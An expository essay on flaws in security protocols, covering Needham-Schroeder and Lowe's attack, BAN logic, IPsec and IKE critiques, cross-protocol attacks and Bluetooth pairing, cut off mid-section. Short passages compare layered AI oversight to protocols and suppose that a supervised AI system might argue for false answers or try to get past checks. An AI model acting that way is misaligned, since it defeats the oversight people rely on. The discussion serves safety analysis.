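# Complexity and failure in security protocols, and what they suggest for layered AI oversight

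## Security protocols, complexity and AI oversight: the basic ideas

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages meant to achieve a security goal, such as keeping information secret or proving who is at the other end, even when an attacker interferes. A phone runs one when it joins a Wi-Fi network, and a browser runs another, Transport Layer Security (TLS), when it opens an encrypted web page. Researchers have published such protocols since the 1970s and have kept finding faults in them, sometimes many years after publication. Security engineers often explain this by saying that complexity is the enemy of security. This explanation is plausible, and it can be checked against the record of protocols. The answer matters to people who work on overseeing advanced AI systems, because many of their proposals also combine several parties, rules and checks.

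### A login in two messages

*A Survey of Authentication Protocol Literature* (Clark and Jacob, 1997) describes a login that is about as simple as a useful protocol gets. A server A and a laptop B share a secret key K, and the login lets A check whether B is really there. In the usual notation, "A → B : message" means A sends the message to B, and E(K : N) means N encrypted with K.

(1) A → B : N

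(2) B → A : E(K : N)

A picks a number N and sends it to B unencrypted. B encrypts N with the key K and sends the result back. A decrypts the reply and checks that it matches N. Only A and B hold K, so A concludes that B is present.

N is a nonce, a number used in only one run of the protocol. Clark and Jacob explain why it has to be random. Suppose A counted upwards instead and had reached 43. An attacker could send 44 to B today, store the reply, and give it to A when A's count reaches 44. B might be switched off by then, and A would learn only that B had encrypted 44 at some point in the past. A wrongly assumes that nobody could have sent the number to B earlier, and a random N makes that assumption true. This gives the protocol freshness, which means that the reply belongs to the current run and is not a recording from an old one.

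Even with a good N, A learns from the login only that B answered after A sent N. B learns nothing about A, and neither learns who will send the next message on the line. A designer who wants either of these guarantees has to add messages or fields, and the protocol grows as a result.

### The attacker, and three versions of one exchange

A protocol can only be called secure against a specified attacker. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, defined the attacker that most later work uses. This attacker can obtain any message on the network and is also a legitimate user, who can start a conversation with anyone and be contacted by others. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) lists the attacker's powers in current terms: to intercept, block, replay, reorder and inject messages. The attacker cannot break the cryptography itself.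 This is called the symbolic attacker model because it treats messages as abstract terms and ignores the strings of bits. It leaves out weak ciphers and covers only faults in the logic of the exchange.

Dolev and Yao wanted a precise model because they thought informal arguments for a protocol's security were "prone to errors". One family of examples in their paper illustrates this using public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message for B with B's public key Kb, but only B can decrypt it. In these examples, A sends B a secret M, and B returns M as an acknowledgement.

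| Version | A → B | B → A | Does M stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | E(Kb : M) | E(Ka : M) | No |
| Named | E(Kb : M, A) | E(Ka : M, B) | Yes |
| Double-wrapped | E(Kb : E(Kb : M), A) | E(Ka : E(Ka : M), B) | No |

In the bare version, B assumes that whoever sends a ciphertext also made it. An attacker can therefore forward A's ciphertext to B under the attacker's own name, and B will return M encrypted for the attacker. The named version prevents this by encrypting the sender's name together with M. B compares that name with the apparent sender, and an attacker who does not know M cannot replace the name. Dolev and Yao prove this version secure in their model.

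The double-wrapped version is insecure, even though its extra layer of encryption looks like a precaution. The sender encrypts M, then encrypts the result again together with the name. Since encrypting for A takes only a public key, an attacker can copy an encrypted message from the network, put a different name beside it and encrypt both for A. A decrypts both layers and returns the contents to the attacker. Two rounds of this reveal M. The design relies on the false assumption that a name in the outer layer authenticates the contents of the inner one.

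The simplest version is insecure, a slightly more complex one is secure, and the most complex one is insecure. All three have two messages and two parties, so counting messages would rank them as equally complex, while counting encryptions and names would put the only secure one in the middle. Three toy examples don't settle anything about real protocols, but they make it hard to believe that every addition is harmful, or that every added layer of protection is at worst useless.

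Informal review means reading and discussing a specification without a mathematical model of it. Formal analysis means stating the protocol, its goals and its attacker mathematically, then proving that the protocol meets those goals or finding a counterexample, usually by machine. *AutoTam* (2026) explains that a proof of secrecy has to hold for every order in which the parties might act and every message the attacker might construct. An efficient algorithm can decide whether secrecy holds for the restricted protocols that Dolev and Yao studied. Once parties can generate new unique values, such as nonces, the problem is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every protocol. Automatic provers therefore use heuristics or search only up to some bound. Even so, *Formalization of security* (2026) describes the Dolev–Yao model as an extensively used basis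 for verifying protocols.

### Where a flaw can sit

The double-wrapped exchange has a design flaw, a fault in the protocol as specified. Every correct implementation has the same fault, so better programming will not fix it.

An implementation flaw is a fault in the code that carries out a protocol whose design may be sound. *Complexity and Security*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, gives an example from a 1986 file-transfer server. A user logged in by sending a name and then a password. If another command arrived between the two, the server rejected it, but only after looking up any account the command mentioned, and the lookup overwrote the record of who was logging in. An anonymous visitor could end up logged in as the system's administrator. The programmer had assumed that a rejected command changes nothing. One of the remedies in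 the slides is to accept only a password after a name, which makes the login both simpler and correct.

*SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography by Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, also treats the security of designs separately from the correctness of code. The distinction matters when counting flaws, because a database of software bugs may contain few design flaws.

Other flaws appear only when sound parts are combined. Suppose A and B also use the key K from the toy login for payments, and B authorises a payment by encrypting the amount with K. An attacker can now send B an amount in place of a login number, and B's reply is a valid authorisation. Each protocol may be secure alone, but the shared key creates a flaw that analysing them separately will miss. Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner (1998), in *Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack*, showed that, given a target protocol,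 an attacker can design a new protocol that is very strong on its own but undermines the target through a shared key. Attacks that use messages from one protocol or mode to defeat another are called cross-protocol attacks.

### What counts as complex

People may mean different things when they call a protocol complex. Design complexity covers the number of messages, roles, modes, options and states, and the interactions among them. A mode is one of several ways to run the same protocol, for instance with certificates or with a key that both sides already hold. A state is what a party has to remember between messages, which is what the file-transfer server got wrong.

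Specifications can also be very long. Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *It Takes a Village* that the Wi-Fi standard runs to over 3,500 pages and came from a working group with more than 300 members, while the documents that define most internet protocols have at most a few hundred pages. Long documents can contain contradictions. The 1981 specification of TCP, the internet's basic transport protocol, showed one reply in a diagram and a different one in a worked example nine pages later, and the official correction came in 1989. Basin and colleagues add that standards seldom state in full the properties a protocol should have. This makes flaws hard to count, because without a stated goal it is debatable whether a surprising behaviour is a flaw.

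Code complexity is easier to measure, in lines of code or in the number of independent paths through a program. Bellovin's slides give a rough theory of why it is harmful. Any line may interact with any other, so the mental effort of understanding n lines grows like n². Splitting the program into m modules cuts this to about m(n/m)² + (mε)², where ε is the small part of each module that the others can see. For 10,000 lines, the undivided figure is 100 million. With 100 modules, and the equivalent of 10 visible lines in each, it falls to 2 million, half of which comes from interaction between modules. Schneier (2000), a cryptographer writing in a newsletter, focuses on that interaction and is more pessimistic about modularity, arguing that security often fails where two modules meet.

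A protocol can be low on one of these measures and high on another. A short specification may allow many modes, and a protocol with few messages may need a lot of code.

Options add complexity quickly, because n yes-or-no options give n(n−1)/2 pairs of options and 2ⁿ complete configurations. Schneier gives the example of ten options, which produce 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. Twenty options produce 190 pairs and about a million configurations, and thirty produce 435 pairs and about a billion. Any configuration could contain a weakness, and there are soon too many to test one by one.

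The count overstates the problem if most configurations add no new ways to fail. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a 2010 guide from the US standards agency, reports that most software failures come from one factor or from two interacting. In a NASA database application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, pairs brought the total to 93% and triples to 98%. Across the systems studied, no failure needed more than six factors. Testing every pair also takes few tests. For a program that has to run on 72 possible platforms, ten tests cover all pairs of components. However, nobody was trying to cause these failures. An attacker could search for the 7% that pair testing would miss, so the figures are better evidence about where faults tend to lie than about how safe a partly tested system is.

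### Economy of mechanism, and what "predicts" would mean

The advice to keep things simple is older than most of these protocols. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles, starting with economy of mechanism: "Keep the design as simple and small as possible." The page, reproduced in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), lecture slides for a university security course, explains that normal use reveals ordinary bugs but not faults that allow improper access, because normal users don't attempt it. Somebody has to find those faults by inspection, such as reading the software line by line, and inspection works only on a small and simple design.

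This argument is about finding flaws, so it holds even if complex designs contain no more flaws per page or line than simple ones. It doesn't address what happens when a machine takes over part of the inspection. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as lessons from experience because there was no complete method for excluding flaws from large systems. Their list also includes separation of privilege, under which a lock with two separately held keys is more robust than a lock with one, because no single accident or deception can open it. A second key adds mechanism, so the two principles can conflict, and the list gives no formula for trading them off.

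Simplicity may be good advice for designers even if complexity is a poor predictor of flaws. To show that complexity predicts flaws, researchers would have to choose a measure of complexity in advance, rank a set of protocols by it, and find that the more complex ones have more flaws. The result would also have to hold after correcting for size and for how hard people looked. If a program with ten times the code has ten times the flaws, its length alone explains the difference. Widely used protocols tend to attract both more options and more researchers, so complex protocols could have more known flaws merely because more people searched them. The bias can also run the other way, when a specification is so tangled that few people read it closely and its flaws stay hidden. Researchers have measured correlations of this sort, but mostly for code, and the sample of protocol designs is small.

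### Oversight of AI systems

Scalable oversight means methods that let a limited judge supervise AI systems whose work the judge could not check alone. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides. Layered oversight applies several checks to the same AI system so that one may catch what another misses. For example, a filter might screen requests, a second model might read the outputs, and a person might review whatever either of them flags. Like security protocols, these arrangements have rules, several parties and possibly an adversary, since an AI system under supervision might argue for a false answer or try to get past a check. A fault could lie in the rules of a debate, in the training of the models that take part, or in the way two checks fit together. Layered oversight also depends on the two-key principle working, and it gives up some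 economy of mechanism. The comparison with security protocols is weakest when it comes to the adversary, because an AI system's abilities are partly unknown and change from one model to the next, whereas Dolev and Yao could list what their attacker can and cannot do, and the proofs in their model depend on that list.

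## How a three-message protocol stayed broken for 17 years (1978–1995)

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, described several protocols for two computers to prove their identities to each other. Schroeder had co-written the 1975 list of design principles, the first of which was economy of mechanism, and one of the new protocols follows it closely. Apart from key lookup, it has three messages, two parties and no options. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, found a design flaw in those three messages.

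### Why the protocol looked right

The full protocol has seven messages. In four of them, A and B ask a server for each other's public keys. If they already have the keys, three messages remain:

(1) A → B : E(Kb : Na, A)

(2) B → A : E(Ka : Na, Nb)

(3) A → B : E(Kb : Nb)

A picks a nonce, Na, and sends it to B with A's name. B decrypts the message, picks another nonce, Nb, and returns both nonces. A checks that Na has come back, then returns Nb, which B checks.

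The reasoning is that only B can decrypt message 1, so whoever returns Na must be B, and only A can decrypt message 2, so whoever returns Nb must be A. Each nonce shows freshness, as in the two-message login, and because it is sent encrypted, it also works like a password that A and B share. Needham and Schroeder suggested that A and B could number their later messages from a secret starting point, such as one of the nonces, so that an outsider could not forge a message with the right number.

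Needham and Schroeder assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every path and alter, copy, replay or forge messages. Eight people commented on drafts, among them Saltzer and Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the first public-key encryption algorithm. Needham and Schroeder still warned that such protocols were prone to "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation", and asked for techniques to verify the protocols.

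### What informal review and the BAN logic concluded

Informal review did find a fault in the other four messages. In 1981 Denning and Sacco pointed out that nothing in the server's replies shows that they are current, so an attacker who has obtained somebody's old secret key can replay the reply that contains the matching public key. Adding timestamps prevents this without changing the three messages above.

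Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) examined the protocol much more closely in *A Logic of Authentication*. They built a logic, now called BAN after their initials, for working out what each party is entitled to believe after each message. For example, if A believes that only A and B know a secret, and A receives an encrypted message containing it, A may conclude that B sent the message. If part of the message is also fresh, A may conclude that B still believes its contents. To apply these rules, an analyst first rewrites each message as a statement. Message 2 becomes a statement by B that Nb is a secret shared between A and B, with Na as proof that the statement comes from B.

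The result was favourable except for the problem of old keys. Burrows and colleagues derived that each party ends up with a secret that it believes the other will accept as theirs alone, and that the two can keep using the nonces to exchange data securely.

"A Logic of Authentication" openly lists the starting assumptions for this derivation. Two of them are that each party believes the other's public key is current. The paper calls these surprising and traces the known weakness to them. The line above contains two more assumptions: A believes that Na is a secret between A and B, and B believes the same of Nb. The paper explains these in half a sentence. Lowe's attack makes B's belief about Nb false. The logic could not have exposed this, because its designers had put untrustworthy participants and the unauthorised release of secrets outside its scope.

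Paulson, in *The Descent of BAN*, calls that choice defensible because other methods existed for investigating leaks. He also notes that the logic could "verify" a protocol that broadcast its session key unencrypted. Analysing secrecy separately from authentication is risky for a protocol like this one, where proof of identity rests on secrecy. If Nb leaks, B loses its reason to believe that A is present.

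Burrows and colleagues also applied the logic to other protocols, and found a replay weakness in the Andrew system's login and two faults in a draft of the X.509 standard. They found one of those faults while translating the protocol into the logic. Four years later, *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols* (1993) credited logics of this kind with the most interesting results in the field, but concluded that no existing method could rigorously prove a protocol secure.

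### The attack and the repair

In Lowe's attack, the attacker C is an ordinary network user with a public key Kc. A chooses to open a session with C, and C then opens a session with B in A's name.

| Step | Session between A and C | Session in which C poses as A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → C : E(Kc : Na, A) | |
| 2 | | C → B : E(Kb : Na, A) |
| 3 | | B → C : E(Ka : Na, Nb) |
| 4 | C → A : E(Ka : Na, Nb) | |
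| 5 | A → C : E(Kc : Nb) | |
| 6 | | C → B : E(Kb : Nb) |

C decrypts A's opening message, encrypts its contents again for B, and sends them on. B replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for A. C intercepts this reply and cannot read it, but forwards it to A unchanged. A takes it for a proper reply from C because it has the right form and contains Na. A decrypts it and returns Nb to C. C now knows Nb and sends it to B, and B concludes that A has opened a session.

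A and B both follow the protocol correctly, and C doesn't break any encryption. The attack works because B wrongly assumes that A will return Nb only to B. Message 2 doesn't identify who created it, so A assumes C did.

In Lowe's example, B is a bank that accepts the nonces as proof of identity, so C can ask it to move £1,000 from A's account to C's. *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, Meadows's 1996 comparison of two analysis tools, adds that digital signatures on the later messages would stop C from impersonating A in them. B would still wrongly believe that A had made contact.

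The repair adds one field to message 2, the name of the sender:

(2) B → A : E(Ka : B, Na, Nb)

At step 4, A would now find B's name where it expects C's, and would stop. Lowe points out that the change follows Abadi and Needham's 1994 rule of naming a party explicitly whenever a message's meaning depends on who that party is. Both men had co-written the BAN paper, and Needham had co-designed the protocol. Even earlier, in 1983, Dolev and Yao had described a secure "named" exchange whose reply also includes the replier's name. They presented it as a variation on a protocol that Needham and Schroeder had suggested.

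### Searching for attacks by machine

The 1995 paper presents the attack without mentioning a tool. A year later, Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* explained how to find it by machine. FDR is a model checker, a program that explores every state a small system can reach. It takes a description of the system and a description of the permitted behaviour, and checks whether the system can produce a sequence of events that isn't permitted.

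Lowe modelled one initiator A, one responder B and one intruder, each with a single nonce. The intruder can intercept any message, decrypt anything encrypted with its own key, build new messages from nonces it knows, and replay encrypted parts that it cannot read. The model tracks which nonces the intruder has learned and which unread messages it has stored. Lowe specified these powers and used FDR to search for a way to combine them into an attack.

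The protocol had to guarantee that A completes a session with B only if B has taken part in a run with A, and that B completes a session with A only if A has started a run with B. FDR confirmed the first guarantee but found a violation of the second. It returned a sequence of eight events, beginning with a user asking A to connect to the intruder, after which B accepts a session with A that A never requested. This is the attack in the table. Meadows explains that FDR extends its sequences step by step, so the first violation it reports is also the shortest.

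FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol. According to Meadows, each check took about 30 seconds and generated 251 states, and most of the time went into preparing the model. A patient person could work through 251 states on paper, so the size of the search does not explain the 17 years. The missing pieces were a written model in which A might talk to someone dishonest and a way to follow every case in it, including the ones that look pointless. Meadows observes that people doing such proofs by hand easily let their intuition about what should happen obscure what actually happens.

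A check with one initiator and one responder doesn't cover a network with thousands of users and sessions, so Lowe extended the result to larger systems with a proof by hand. Suppose an attacker in a large system convinces B that A is present. B has sent E(Ka : B, Na, Nb), and the attacker must answer with Nb but cannot decrypt the message. Lowe proves that the attacker can only replay it as message 2 of another run and learn Nb from what follows. The initiator of that run must be A, because nobody else can decrypt the message. The message contains B's name, so A continues only if it started the run with B. A therefore did start a run with B, and B has not been deceived.

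A similar argument shows that an attack on A would need no more than two runs, which the small model already covers. Several attackers working together can do no more than one, because their attack still works if we rename all their identities, keys and nonces to those of a single attacker.

The proof assumes that secret keys stay secret, that the parties can tell the encrypted parts of different messages apart, and that an attacker cannot cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. Lowe notes that cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, can violate the last assumption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved the repaired protocol secure when implemented with standard, provably secure cryptography, not just for an idealised version of encryption.

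Meadows also examined the protocol with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, which starts from an insecure state and searches backwards for ways to reach it, with no limit on the number of runs. It reproduced Lowe's attack and found others in which a party mistakes a nonce for a name. The search for violations of B's guarantee in the original protocol grew too large for the computer. The same search on the repaired protocol finished automatically in just under an hour, after 689 states, and found no violations.

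The added name also blocked a second kind of attack. Messages 1 and 2 of the original protocol each contain two items, so a party that cannot tell names from nonces may mistake one message for the other. In the repaired version, the three messages contain two, three and one items, so a party that counts the items can tell the messages apart. In Meadows's tests, the longer message 2 also made the protocol easier to verify.

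### Whether the attacker had changed

Some researchers think it unfair to call the 1978 design broken. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, argue that Needham and Schroeder assumed people would only try to communicate securely with parties they trusted. The now-standard attacker model came later, and readers then assumed that Needham and Schroeder had tried to meet it and failed. Paulson also treats the attack as a disagreement about working assumptions, since the traditional threat model put all the criminals outside the system. Anderson and Bond write that Needham and Schroeder claimed only that the shared-key protocol in the same 1978 paper protected honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

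The original text only partly supports this. Needham and Schroeder did write that they were serving "principals that choose to communicate securely", but they were contrasting this with systems that force everyone to do so, not addressing whether everyone is honest. They also considered at least one dishonest insider. In their shared-key protocol, the server's reply to A includes the name of the intended partner. They explain that without it, an intruder could alter A's request and leave A unknowingly talking to some X instead of B. The attack requires X to have a key registered with the server. The remedy, as in Lowe's repair, is to put a name inside the encrypted message. They did not discuss the case where A knowingly opens a session with X, and X uses it to deceive B.

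That possibility was in print long before 1995. Dolev, Even and Karp (1982) described a saboteur who may be a legitimate user and who starts runs with other users to exploit their responses, much as C does. Dolev and Yao made the same assumption a year later. Their algorithm handled names but had no operation for checking nonces, so nobody could apply it directly to this protocol. Burrows and colleagues cited Dolev and Yao when they left untrustworthy participants out of their logic. The objection is a reasonable defence of the 1978 authors, but it explains much less about the following decade.

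B also has to rely on A to follow the rule "only talk to people you trust." If A breaks it, B is the one deceived, and B cannot see whom else A is talking to. The protocol was meant for large networks, where B has no way to check that A is following the rule.

### Small protocols and unlimited runs

This history counts against a simple version of the complexity thesis. The protocol was about as small as a mutual login can be, and the repair made it slightly larger. One case cannot rule out that more complex protocols have more flaws on average, but it does show that very skilled people can miss a flaw for a long time in a design small enough to inspect.

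One reason is that even a short protocol can behave in an unlimited number of ways, because an attacker can start any number of runs and mix their messages. Two runs of three messages can interleave in 20 orders, one of which Lowe's attack uses. Three runs can interleave in 1,680 orders, and five in about 168 million. For each order, the attacker can also choose what to send.

Durgin and colleagues proved in 1999 that secrecy is undecidable when the number of runs is unlimited. Ramanujam and Suresh note in *Decidability of context-explicit security protocols* that the result holds even when messages have a maximum length, provided that the parties can keep generating new nonces.

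Liang and Verma prove a related result using two-counter machines, simple computers that can only raise, lower and test two numbers but can carry out any computation given enough time. No algorithm can tell in general whether such a machine will ever stop. They translate each machine into a protocol so that an attacker can learn the secret if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that judged every protocol correctly could therefore also tell whether any of these machines stops, so no such algorithm can exist.

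No complexity score that a program can compute from a protocol's text, such as its number of messages or options, can separate secure protocols from insecure ones without error, because a score that did would be an algorithm of this kind. Such a score can at best be a useful predictor.

If the number of runs is fixed in advance, an algorithm can always determine whether an attack exists, but it may take very long. Rusinowitch and Turuani proved in *Protocol Insecurity with Finite Number of Sessions is NP-complete* (2001) that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every other problem in NP. Computer scientists generally expect that no such method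 exists.

Here the proposed solution is an attack, described by the order of its steps and the messages the attacker forges. Those messages must be short enough to write down in a reasonable time. Rusinowitch and Turuani showed that messages of moderate size are enough, if repeated parts are stored only once. Liang and Verma (2008), in *A Note on An NP-completeness Proof for Cryptographic Protocol Insecurity*, found a non-trivial error in a version of this proof and corrected it, so the theorem still holds.

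Both results describe the worst case over a whole class of protocols, so a particular protocol can still be easy to analyse, as Needham and Schroeder's was once Lowe had modelled it. Küsters (2004) explains in *On the decidability of cryptographic protocols with open-ended data structures* that whether an algorithm can decide if a protocol is secure depends on features of the analysis, including whether it limits the number of interleaved runs.

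For many real protocols, the limit does not have to be arbitrary. A party to a typical protocol remembers only a small, fixed amount during each run, which suggests that after some number of runs, more runs give an attacker nothing new. In *A Bound on Attacks on Authentication Protocols*, Stoller proves such a bound for a large class of protocols, including Lowe's repaired version. For these protocols, a search up to the bound can replace the kind of argument Lowe had to construct by hand.

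## How complexity became the standard explanation (1997–2011)

While researchers were learning to check three-message protocols by machine, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes most of the internet's technical standards, was finishing a much larger protocol called IPsec. It encrypts and authenticates individual internet packets, and companies use it mainly for virtual private networks, which link offices and remote workers over the public internet. In February 1999, the cryptographers Ferguson and Schneier examined the November 1998 specifications and were disappointed. They blamed the protocol's complexity, writing in *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec* that "security's worst enemy is complexity."

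### The case against IPsec

One part of IPsec protects packets, and another, the Internet Key Exchange (IKE), lets two machines agree on keys. Ferguson and Schneier counted four ways just to authenticate a packet. The sender can use the AH format, which only authenticates, or the ESP format, which can encrypt, authenticate or do both. Either format can run in transport mode, which keeps the packet's original header in place, or in tunnel mode, which wraps the whole packet inside a new one.

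They thought the differences were minor. They wanted to drop transport mode and AH and make authentication compulsory in ESP, which would leave one of the four combinations of mode and protocol. Because tunnel mode uses more bandwidth, they also proposed compressing headers, which would add another mechanism.

Part of Ferguson and Schneier's argument is the count of interacting options that Schneier repeated in the 2000 newsletter. The rest, like Saltzer and Schroeder's case for simplicity, starts from the point that ordinary use doesn't reveal security holes. Programmers build large systems by writing a piece, trying it and fixing whatever fails, and this cycle leaves the holes in place. Ferguson and Schneier compare the result to a program that nobody ran during development. They claim that the number of errors and the difficulty of expert review both grow much faster than complexity does,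 but they measured neither.

They traced the excess options to the committee process, in which members add features to satisfy rival factions. They suggested the US government's contest for a new encryption algorithm as a better model, because small teams submitted complete designs and the organisers only chose among them. The comparison is uneven, because a cipher does one well-defined job, while IPsec has to fit into existing networks.

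Despite all this, Ferguson and Schneier judged IPsec "probably the best IP security protocol available", and much better than Microsoft's PPTP. They advised against using it to protect valuable data, but advised even more strongly against the alternatives, and recommended IPsec over an unprotected network. They didn't say that the worse protocols were more complex, so their ranking doesn't support the thesis.

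### Faults found and faults feared

The evaluation contains specific faults as well as complaints that IPsec was too hard to analyse. These are the main faults:

| Fault | Assumption that fails | Does it need a choice of options? |
|---|---|---|
| A receiver accepts an old packet and decrypts it into garbage | A packet that passes the authentication check will be decrypted with the right key | Yes: AH with hand-set keys, plus encryption-only ESP |
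| An impostor passes IKE's login by returning the initiator's own values | Only the other party could have produced the reply | No |
| An attacker makes the initiator use the weakest algorithm on offer | Both sides have seen the same choice of algorithm | Yes: a list with a weak algorithm on it |
| Traffic in both directions may use the same key | The two sides will pick different index numbers | No |
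| An impostor learns the initiator's identity and then breaks off | Whoever answers is the intended partner | No |

A protocol with a single mode could have three of these five faults. The first four also resemble the fault in the 1978 protocol, where message 2 lacked B's name. In each, a calculation leaves out something it should cover: the decryption key, the sender's role, the chosen algorithm or the direction of traffic.

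Other complaints were about how hard the system was to understand. The documents stated no overall goals and gave no reasons for design choices, and the specification of IKE's underlying framework contradicted itself in places. Ferguson and Schneier admitted that they did not fully understand the system and expected to have missed weaknesses. Their difficulty fits the original argument for economy of mechanism, which was that simpler designs are easier to inspect, but it is little evidence of how many flaws the system had.

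Unclear specifications can cause flaws as well as hide them. In *Analysis of the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Using the NRL Protocol Analyzer*, Meadows found ambiguities and omissions in the IKE specification that would have allowed attacks on some implementations. Two programmers could both follow such a specification, and only one might produce a secure program.

### Kent's reply

Stephen Kent, who had co-written the core IPsec specifications, answered a draft of the evaluation point by point. He denied that the four ways of authenticating a packet were equivalent. A gateway that protects a whole office network needs tunnel mode, while two computers talking directly rarely do. Authenticating with ESP takes less computation than with AH, which has to pick out the header fields that may change on the way. Encryption without authentication can suit voice calls over a radio link, where packets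 are small, authentication adds 12 bytes to each, and the application may do its own checking. Many customers also wanted the fine-grained rules that the draft called unnecessary, because they were buying IPsec to control access.

Kent also pointed out that some of the critics' suggestions would add complexity. Their draft proposed a second, very short authentication code so that receivers could discard fake packets quickly. It also proposed protection against replays when administrators set keys by hand. The working group had ruled that out because machines were too likely to lose count of the packets. Neither suggestion is in the final version.

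These examples show that simplification would have disadvantaged some users, but they don't settle whether the options made IPsec less secure. Kent's objections all concern packet protection, and he didn't answer the attacks on IKE. He even blamed the committee process for two features, a packet-by-packet choice of mode and a compulsory check for weak keys.

### A smaller key exchange

Radia Perlman and Charlie Kaufman, two network security engineers, made a similar case against IKE in 2000. They counted eight variants of its first phase, because each of four authentication methods could use a longer "main" or a shorter "aggressive" exchange, and they proposed discarding most of them. The main-mode variant for parties that already shared a key barely worked. It encrypted the initiator's name under a key derived from the shared one, so the responder had to know who the initiator was before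 it could read the name. The standard worked around this by using the initiator's network address as identification, which doesn't work for a traveller whose address keeps changing.

The successor, IKEv2, edited by Kaufman, came out in 2005. It replaced the eight variants with one four-message exchange and dropped both ways of authenticating by public-key encryption, and its specification took one document instead of three. It also corrected faults listed in the table. Each side now authenticates its whole first message, including the algorithms it offers or chooses, and the two directions use different keys drawn from a common stream. These corrections would also have worked in a protocol with eight variants. That year's packet standards kept transport mode, made AH optional, and no longer required support for encryption without authentication.

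Earlier formal analyses had simplified IKE or examined its subprotocols separately. In 2011 Cas Cremers used an automatic tool to analyze many configurations of IKEv1 and IKEv2 against several kinds of attacker, including some who could obtain the parties' keys. He found previously unreported authentication weaknesses in both versions, so IKEv2, though smaller, still had faults that years of informal review had missed.

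Later work was more favorable to IKEv2. *Privacy Preserving Authenticated Key Exchange and the Case of IKEv2* (2020) proves that the cryptographic core of its signature-based mode gives strong guarantees about the keys and hides the parties' identities in successful runs. The identity guarantee does not cover the impostor in the last row of the table, who breaks the run off. The signature mode follows SIGMA, a family of protocols that already had a security proof, so having fewer variants is only one possible reason IKEv2 is better.

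IPsec also kept growing. Frankel and Krishnan (2011) wrote in *IP Security (IPsec) and Internet Key Exchange (IKE) Document Roadmap* that the documents that define or use IPsec and IKE had "greatly proliferated" and came from many working groups. Heider and Loebenberger, who modelled IKEv2 formally, expect significant further changes to it as it adopts quantum-resistant cryptography.

### Which configurations failed

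Jean Paul Degabriele and Kenneth Paterson attacked particular configurations of IPsec, and their results support only half of the 1999 advice. In 2007 they broke encryption-only ESP in any implementation that follows the standard. Encryption-only ESP is safe only if an attacker who cannot read a packet gains nothing by altering it. But a receiver that decrypts an altered packet still reacts to it, for instance with an error message, and the reactions reveal something about the contents. Kent had relied on the application's check, which comes too late, after the receiver has handled the packet. Ferguson and Schneier were right to want encryption-only ESP removed.

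In 2010 Degabriele and Paterson recovered plaintext from every IPsec configuration that authenticates a packet first and encrypts it afterwards. In that order, the receiver has to decrypt a packet and start processing it before checking whether it is genuine. ESP on its own encrypts first and then authenticates the ciphertext, which Ferguson and Schneier had called the wrong order. They wanted IPsec to authenticate the plaintext, and would accept authenticated ciphertext only if the check also covered the decryption key. Kent had defended ESP's order as a deliberate choice that lets a receiver discard forgeries without decrypting them, and this property also prevents Degabriele and Paterson's attacks.

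IPsec's flexibility contributed to its failures, since the standard allowed unsafe combinations alongside safe ones. However, cutting options helps only if the designers keep a good one. The reviewers who complained most about complexity preferred the order of encryption and authentication that later failed.

### Secure protocols that undo each other

Even Lowe's repaired protocol can fall to the kind of attack that Kelsey and colleagues described in 1997, in which a second protocol uses the same key. Lowe's version opens with A → B : E(Kb : Na, A), and it relies on Na staying secret. Suppose B uses the same key for a login that lets A check whether B is there:

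(1) A → B : E(Kb : N, A)

(2) B → A : N

The login is sound, because only B can decrypt N, and N doesn't need to stay secret afterwards. But an attacker can intercept the opening message of Lowe's protocol and deliver it to B as a login. B decrypts it and returns Na unencrypted. The attacker can now answer A in B's name, and A will believe it shares secrets with B. Lowe's proof still holds for Lowe's protocol, but it assumes B decrypts messages only as that protocol prescribes.

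A proof about one protocol therefore holds only under certain assumptions about everything else that uses its keys. A similar interaction later broke SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware components.

An attacker could rarely write the second protocol, so it matters how often existing protocols expose each other to attack. Cremers tested 30 published protocols in combinations of two and three, assuming that they shared keys and ran in the same environment. *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks* (2006) reports that 23 of the 30 were vulnerable to attacks using another protocol's messages. Cremers found 38 attacks when a party could always tell a nonce from a name or a key, 41 when it could mistake one simple value for another, and 83 when it could mistake any message part for any other. *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols* later re-examined known examples with a newer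 tool, the Tamarin prover, and found further attacks.

The figure of 23 out of 30 suggests that clashes are common once protocols share keys. It does not estimate how many deployed systems are vulnerable, because most of these protocols never shared keys in practice. As a remedy, Cremers suggested tagging messages so that nobody can mistake one protocol's message for another's. In the example above, B would see that the opening message did not belong to the login. Ferguson and Schneier had similarly wanted every authenticated string in IPsec to be marked with its function. Tags make each message slightly longer, but they make each protocol easier to analyse alone.

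### Confusing two Bluetooth modes

Modes of a single standard are more likely to share secrets than separate protocols are, and Bluetooth has many modes. Two Bluetooth devices agree on a key by pairing, in either an older "Legacy" mode or a newer "Secure" one. *Tamarin-based Analysis of Bluetooth Uncovers Two Practical Pairing Confusion Attacks* (Claverie, Avoine and colleagues, 2023) models every key agreement in the standard and distinguishes 13 variants in one of Bluetooth's three technologies, 11 in another and 8 in the third.

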